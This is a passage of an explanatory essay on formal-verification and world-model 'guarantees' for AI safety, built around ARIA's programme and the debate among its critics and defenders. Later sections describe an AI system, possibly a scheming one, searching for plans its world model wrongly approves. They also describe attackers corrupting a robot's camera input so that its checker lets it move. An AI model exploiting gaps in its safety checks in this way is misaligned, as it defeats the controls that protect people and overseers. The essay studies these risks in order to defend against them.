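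The applications part changed next. ARIA let the existing projects run to their planned end but cancelled the second phase and redirected the money. That phase would have deployed AI systems with quantitative guarantees in physical settings, to demonstrate a much safer way to give people access to dangerous AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA explains that this plan assumed the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, and that the assumption proved false.

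Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became director. In her revised plan of May 2026, she moves the £18 million to the tools. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

Physical systems remain a longer-term aim. Ammann describes a possible design in which a single certificate would cover a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller together. The tools are also meant to help people find hidden assumptions and check whether new observations still fit the model. As AI takes over the search for proofs, she expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them.

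#### Results so far

The verifier has improved most. Verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, Ammann says in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an appeal for applicants. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, AI models without special training produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that its AI model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

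There are no comparable results for world models. ARIA's theorists are working on the languages in which people and AI systems would write these models. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the intended output as a dissertation-length definition of these languages, and lists some of the theory projects as closed and others as active. Even with a perfect language, somebody would still have to find out how brakes, patients or power grids behave.

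The team that ARIA features most prominently has begun to do this for medicines. Researchers led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. They are now working with companies to build and test AI tools. ARIA doesn't report how closely the models' predictions match real supply chains, and none of its accounts of the programme gives a measured gap between a world model and reality. For the robot, that gap is the difference between the 2 in the equations and the 1.6 on the warehouse floor. Measuring such a gap would show how large the allowance for error has to be.

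Cybersecurity may produce useful evidence sooner. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to prove properties of real software and hardware. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. In her appeal, Ammann planned for teams to work in eight-week sprints and for independent attackers to test what they deliver at the end of each one. The world models here are mostly threat models and descriptions of processors and other software, so these projects will provide little evidence about brakes or patients. But if ARIA publishes each successful attack and whether it exploited a flaw in the proof, the specification or an assumption, it will provide a list of failures alongside the number of attempts, which no survey of verified systems has yet done.

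## Whether the recorded failures count against world-model guarantees

None of the recorded failures involved an advanced AI system with the kind of guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, so they count for or against such guarantees only by analogy. In 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that formal verification will not give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library used by about a million developers, argued against the idea from an engineer's perspective in a talk the same year. Nora Ammann, now the director of ARIA's programme, replied to both. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, defended it in several exchanges.

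### Unknown laws and missing data

Proofs apply to systems with complete rules, such as chess or a programming language. Dickson argued that physics, chemistry and biology have no such rules. Omohundro disagreed about physics and wrote, citing the physicist Sean Carroll, that the known laws accurately predict every experiment people can do, except in extremes such as black holes. A critic replied that someone who knew only those laws couldn't work out how water freezes under pressure, and that engineers therefore rely on separate rules based on measurements of each material and situation.

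The recorded failures hardly bear on this dispute, because investigators have not traced any of them to an unknown law of nature. People had known since 1946 that the moon reflects radar signals, and the Ariane engineers could have looked up the new rocket's trajectory, but both facts were left out. A complete theory of physics would not have prevented either failure, which is a problem for both sides.

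Dickson also argued that predicting whether a new virus would harm someone would require simulating it inside a whole human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need detailed data about the body to start from. Mapping one-millionth of a human brain took Google's researchers years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

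Ammann answers that a guarantee doesn't need an exact prediction. A model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. For viruses, she suggests checking whether any viral protein can get the virus into a human cell by interacting with a protein on the cell's surface. If a virus had 30 proteins and the list of surface proteins had 5,000 (invented figures), there would be 150,000 pairs to check. That would take a lot of chemistry, but far less than simulating a body. Ammann admits that the check would also block some useful gene therapies. It also covers only one route to harm, and Dickson had mentioned another, in which somebody uses gene-editing tools to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

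Omohundro would avoid the biology by having a biosafety board approve a list of permitted sequences and proving only that the DNA synthesis machine will not make anything else. This is a good reply to Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who said in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". It also fits the record, in which proofs have worked best for narrow properties of software. However, the guarantee would no longer cover whether the approved sequences are harmless.

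On the whole, the cases weaken the objection about data. A correct upper limit on the horizontal bias would have exposed Ariane's overflow without a complete description of the rocket. The sensor failures are a bigger problem for Ammann's argument. On the 737 MAX, a correct range for the reading of a broken angle-of-attack sensor would have included every possible angle, and nobody could have proved anything useful from that. The remedy was to compare the sensor's reading with that of a second sensor.

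### Approximate models and safety margins

Engineers already get good results from imperfect models. Omohundro cites the world's roughly five million bridges, which rarely collapse. Their designers use equations, tables of material strengths and rules whose limits they know. A proof checker could confirm that an AI-designed bridge follows the same rules, and anyone could rerun the check without trusting the designer.

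In Omohundro's *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (2024), an online exchange, Jobst Heitzig objected that all models are wrong to some extent, so it is unclear what a "guarantee" based on one guarantees. Ammann holds that it guarantees safety relative to the stated assumptions, and that other approaches to AI safety also make assumptions about the world but leave them unstated.

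Margins work when a number in the model is slightly off. Murray's extra margin for rounding errors repaired his robustness certificates, and a cautious estimate of braking power would protect the warehouse robot with worn brakes. Margins work much less well when the model leaves something out. The Airbus at Warsaw was easily heavy enough to compress both landing gear legs, but its wings were still carrying too much of its weight. No margin on radar signal strength would have added the moon to the Thule computer's model.

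Bridge designers mostly deal with errors of the first kind, because they have had centuries to learn, partly from collapses, which forces act on a bridge. Nobody has that kind of experience with the effects of advanced AI.

Heitzig doubted that probabilities suit human behaviour or unique events, and preferred to plan for the worst case. A worst-case model of TCAS would let pilots do anything, including descend when told to climb, so no theorem could guarantee separation. TCAS would therefore have failed a worst-case verification in 1997. That would have been an accurate warning about pilots, but most passengers would still rather fly with TCAS than without it.

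### Whether the problem has only moved

Hatfield-Dodds called formal verification an important part of a portfolio, but gave three reasons why he thinks people overrate it for AI. One is that even small modern AI models are far too big to verify. He added that a verifier's conclusions will be "completely irrelevant" if it treats the models' floating-point numbers as real numbers. Ammann largely agrees that the models are too big to verify, but points out that the guarantee concerns the world model and the proposed output, so the AI itself can stay unverified. The laboratory tests suggest that Hatfield-Dodds overstated the arithmetic problem, which seems to have done no practical harm to Murray's ordinary networks.

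His second, more serious reason is that someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He thinks the proposal leaves the problem unsolved and has "just moved it around a bit". He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

Moving a problem can be worthwhile if people can then examine it, as they could with the assumption about TCAS pilots but not with Ariane's assumption. But an explicit assumption helps only if somebody checks it. The conditions of the two WPA2 theorems were public for 12 years before anyone exploited the gap between them, and Boeing checked its stated assumption about pilots in a simulation that was too easy. The cases therefore weaken the objection but do not refute it.

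High predictive accuracy would not show that a world model is adequate either. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey that draws on 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that safety can't be inferred from predictive accuracy alone, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning, execution and later updates. Even a model that predicts 999 out of 1,000 braking distances correctly may be wrong in the only case where a person is in the way.

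The third reason concerns proposals to replace general AI with verified software and "tool AI" that only answers questions. Hatfield-Dodds thinks such tools would do worse than machine learning at many tasks, and that anyone could turn one into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answers. Omohundro replies that a gatekeeper can refuse any action that comes without a proof. No recorded failure bears on this argument, which is about competition and misuse.

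### Precedents, and which machine the proof describes

Dickson also argued that no engineered system has ever had a proof of its behaviour in the physical world. His main example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but they had proved nothing about the landing. By the figures he cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and programming accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%. Similarly, perfect decision software would hardly have improved the Maeslant barrier's reliability.

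Conditional proofs about physical systems already exist, so it is an exaggeration to say that world-model guarantees have no precedents. One participant in the debate pointed to the ACAS X proof, which covers the motion of aircraft as well as software. Another answered that the proof assumes pilots respond correctly and nothing breaks. The VeriPhy project went further in one respect by checking its physical assumptions on a real robot while it was moving. A quantitative guarantee would also need the probability that the conditions hold, which none of these theorems can provide.

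A valid proof applies to a machine only if the machine matches the design that was proved. Dickson asked how the owner of a certified DNA synthesiser would know that its wiring matches the design in the proof. He thought that only intensive and continuous inspection could establish this. The cases support him, since the hand-edited code in the transputer, the Wi-Fi chips with the Kr00k flaw and the unchecked file in libcrux all lacked the proof that people might have expected.

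Ammann would attach a cryptographic signature to the certificate and rely on tamper-resistant hardware. That could have caught the edited code, but it would not help with the warehouse robot's brakes, because wear on the brake pads doesn't change the signature.

### Several layers of defence

Robin Bloomfield, a safety researcher at City St George's in London, and John Rushby approach AI from the tradition of certified aircraft and nuclear plants, where engineers try to understand a critical component thoroughly before trusting it. Engineers cannot understand a large neural network this well, so in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding the AI with simpler guards and several layers of defence. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they complain that attention has shifted from the "safe use of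 AI" to "safe AI" and argue that it should shift back.

This sounds close to the gatekeeper that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider guaranteed safe AI speculative. They are cautious because a guard is only as good as its model of the surroundings. In a self-driving car, another machine-learning system builds that model from camera images, and *Models Are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) maintains that nobody can assure its accuracy. The paper discusses how predictive processing might help. The system keeps predicting what its sensors will report and uses its errors to correct the model. A large error can also serve as an alarm, as in ModelPlex.

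The recorded failures support using several layers of protection, as long as the layers can fail separately. If each of three guards misses one dangerous command in 100 and their mistakes are independent, only one dangerous command in a million will get past all three. But if all three use the same world model, and it misjudges one dangerous command in 1,000, about one in 1,000 will get past them all. Ariane's backup unit didn't help because it was identical to the primary one. Layers can also conflict, as the controller's instruction and the TCAS advisories did over Lake Constance.

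Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, would make the last layer physical. Like a circuit breaker, it would limit an AI-controlled machine's speed, force or reach whatever its software did. Young's reason is that no specification can fully capture an ambiguous idea such as harm. If O stands for what really counts as harm and I for the specification, Young claims that

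$$I(O; I) < H(O)$$

H(O) is the total uncertainty about what counts as harm, and the left-hand side is how much of it the specification resolves. Some uncertainty always remains, but an incomplete specification can still be safe if it errs on the side of caution. For example, a rule that the robot must never move prevents all harmful movements without identifying them. The missing information makes the system less useful. The cases don't really test Young's claim, since the wrong specifications in libcrux and SP1 Hypercube were mostly mistakes in formulas and conditions. A physical limit also has its own assumptions, and it would do little to stop an AI system from causing harm by writing software or persuading people.

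### An AI system that searches for the model's mistakes

A capable AI system could search for plans that its world model wrongly classifies as safe, so the system's outputs might depend on what the model leaves out. The weather at Warsaw did not depend in this way on what the A320's designers had assumed. This is the most important difference between the accidents and the proposed use of world models, and it means the accidents understate the risk.

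An AI system needn't be hostile to keep choosing actions that its world model wrongly represents as safe. Suppose the warehouse's model doesn't record that a machine leaks oil in one aisle. Human drivers avoid that aisle, so the model's traffic data show it as empty. An AI system looking for the fastest route will repeatedly choose it because the model includes the low traffic but not the oil that causes it.

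A system that searches among plans can be much more likely to choose a dangerous one than a system that picks at random. If a random plan from those the model approves has a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, ten million approved plans will contain about ten dangerous ones. A system that searches for whatever makes those ten attractive may find one every time. Experience of ordinary operation therefore gives the wrong value of ε, the model's chance of going wrong at each step, for a system that searches.

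Murray's experiments come closest to measuring this effect, because false certificates appeared at practical sizes only after he chose the weights to exploit rounding errors. The attacks on protocols and processors suggest the same effect. For example, WPA2 nonces had probably repeated harmlessly before KRACK.

Critics of Omohundro's bridge example made the same point. They argued that design rules produce good bridges when the engineer wants the bridge to stand, but an engineer who wanted it to fall could probably follow every rule and still make it fall. Omohundro accepts that present engineering practice would not withstand a powerful adversary, and thinks this makes proof more necessary. He cites Rowhammer, an attack that reads certain memory cells so rapidly that bits in neighbouring cells flip. He believes that only a formal model of the electrical effect could end the contest between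 attackers and defenders. That may be true, but Rowhammer exploited a physical level below the programmers' model, and a deeper model might also have a level below it that an attacker could exploit.

#### Limiting the choice

Ammann's defence is to demand a proof that the approved solution is the only one. The AI system can then give that answer or refuse, and has no other way to influence events. If this is too strict, one can limit how many solutions it may choose from. Suppose it has N options, selected without its influence, and each has a probability p of being one that the model has misjudged. Then

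$$P(\text{at least one dangerous option}) \le Np$$

If p is one in a million, the bound is one in 1,000 for 1,000 options and one in a million for a single option.

This does address the risk of a scheming AI, but it doesn't solve the problem of the oily aisle. To make the solution unique, the specification might require the fastest route, and the fastest route in the model goes through the oil. The danger then comes from searching for the best plan, regardless of who or what does the search.

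Ammann also limits her proposal to AI systems that might exploit human psychology or help criminals cause large-scale harm, but could not discover and use new physical principles by simulation alone. She considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots and for anything that depends on what particular people do, and better suited to well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains. Within these limits, the search for errors in the model would be less dangerous, though Spectre and KRACK required no new physics.

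#### Attacks from outside

An outsider can also attack the checker. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of threats to robots and similar machines, describes a mobile robot arm whose movements a world model must approve. An attacker corrupts the camera image, the model predicts three seconds without an obstacle, and the arm moves. The prediction may be correct given the corrupted image, much as MCAS correctly processed a false angle. The survey notes that a text filter, a checker of written rules and a world model fail under different assumptions, which is a reason to use more than one of them.

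One proposed defence is to correct the model as it runs. *When World Models Lie* (2026) considers a robot whose learned world model gives each situation a safety value. If the model's predictions are wrong, the safety filter can become overconfident in situations that are unsafe. The method compares predictions with new observations, estimates the error and adjusts the safety value to allow for it. This should help with worn brakes, since every stop provides some evidence of the wear, but it should help less with a system that behaves normally until it reaches a situation in which the model has never made a prediction.

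### When there is no second attempt

Most of the recorded failures led to a repair. Airbus changed the filter that let the false spikes through, and Ariane 5 flew again. But the first repair was not always enough, as the later false alarms at Thule and the new attacks on WPA2 showed. If an advanced AI system caused a global catastrophe, there might be no one able to make even the first repair.

Bloomfield and Rushby recognise this limit in their own tradition. Safety engineers learn from incidents and build systems that can recover, but this approach does not carry over directly to existential risks. They also warn about fat tails, where a few enormous losses can outweigh all the ordinary ones combined. A long record of small, well-repaired incidents then provides little evidence about the worst case.

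This difference counts against testing at least as much as against proof. Tests and trial deployments find a fault by letting it occur somewhere, whereas a proof can rule it out in advance, which is one of the main reasons people want guarantees. But in the recorded cases, people discovered many of the assumptions behind the proofs only when something failed.

The exceptions include the Selfie attack on TLS 1.3 and the prefetcher leak in Apple's chips, which researchers found before anyone was known to have suffered from either. Researchers also used the ACAS X theorem to find questionable advisories on paper, and the engineers at Roissy discovered the faults in their inherited requirements while building a formal model. So a deliberate search can sometimes find an error before it causes an accident. Most of these searches were cheap and safe, since a failed attack on a laboratory computer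 costs little and harms no one, but nobody can test a world model of pandemics in the same way.

Ammann would reduce the stakes of each decision by having guarantees cover only a short time. In one version of the Simplex architecture, the proof has to cover only the next two steps. This works for a robot or a power grid that can return to a safe state, but it helps much less when the first wrong step is irreversible.

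### Cheap proofs and expensive measurements

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) wrote that formal verification had been "a bit of a fringe pursuit" for decades and forecast that AI would bring it into mainstream software engineering. Claude's proofs about open-source libraries suggest that this shift is under way.

Dickson expected AI to help with theorem proving, but thought that major help against significant AI threats would come only with superintelligence, if at all. That prediction has already proved wrong for software security. He has been right so far about modelling the physical world, which he considered the hardest part. ARIA's programme has not yet reported a comparable result there.

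AI also makes false assumptions about software easier to find. An AI agent found the overflow in Lean's runtime, and another noticed that a theorem about SP1 Hypercube had contradictory conditions. As such errors become rarer, a larger share of the remaining doubt will be about the physical world and people, and better proofs won't reduce that doubt.

The same kind of search is far slower outside a computer. The agent that tested lean-zip ran about 106 million tests in 19 hours. If one braking test takes half a minute, a single robot would need about 100 years to do as many. A simulator would be faster, but it would rely on the model that the tests are supposed to check.

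AI systems can still help people write world models. Ammann expects them to draft parts of a model, suggest changes and produce surprising examples that reveal gaps. She doesn't want them to write the whole model, because an AI system that wrote its own world model could introduce the mistakes itself.
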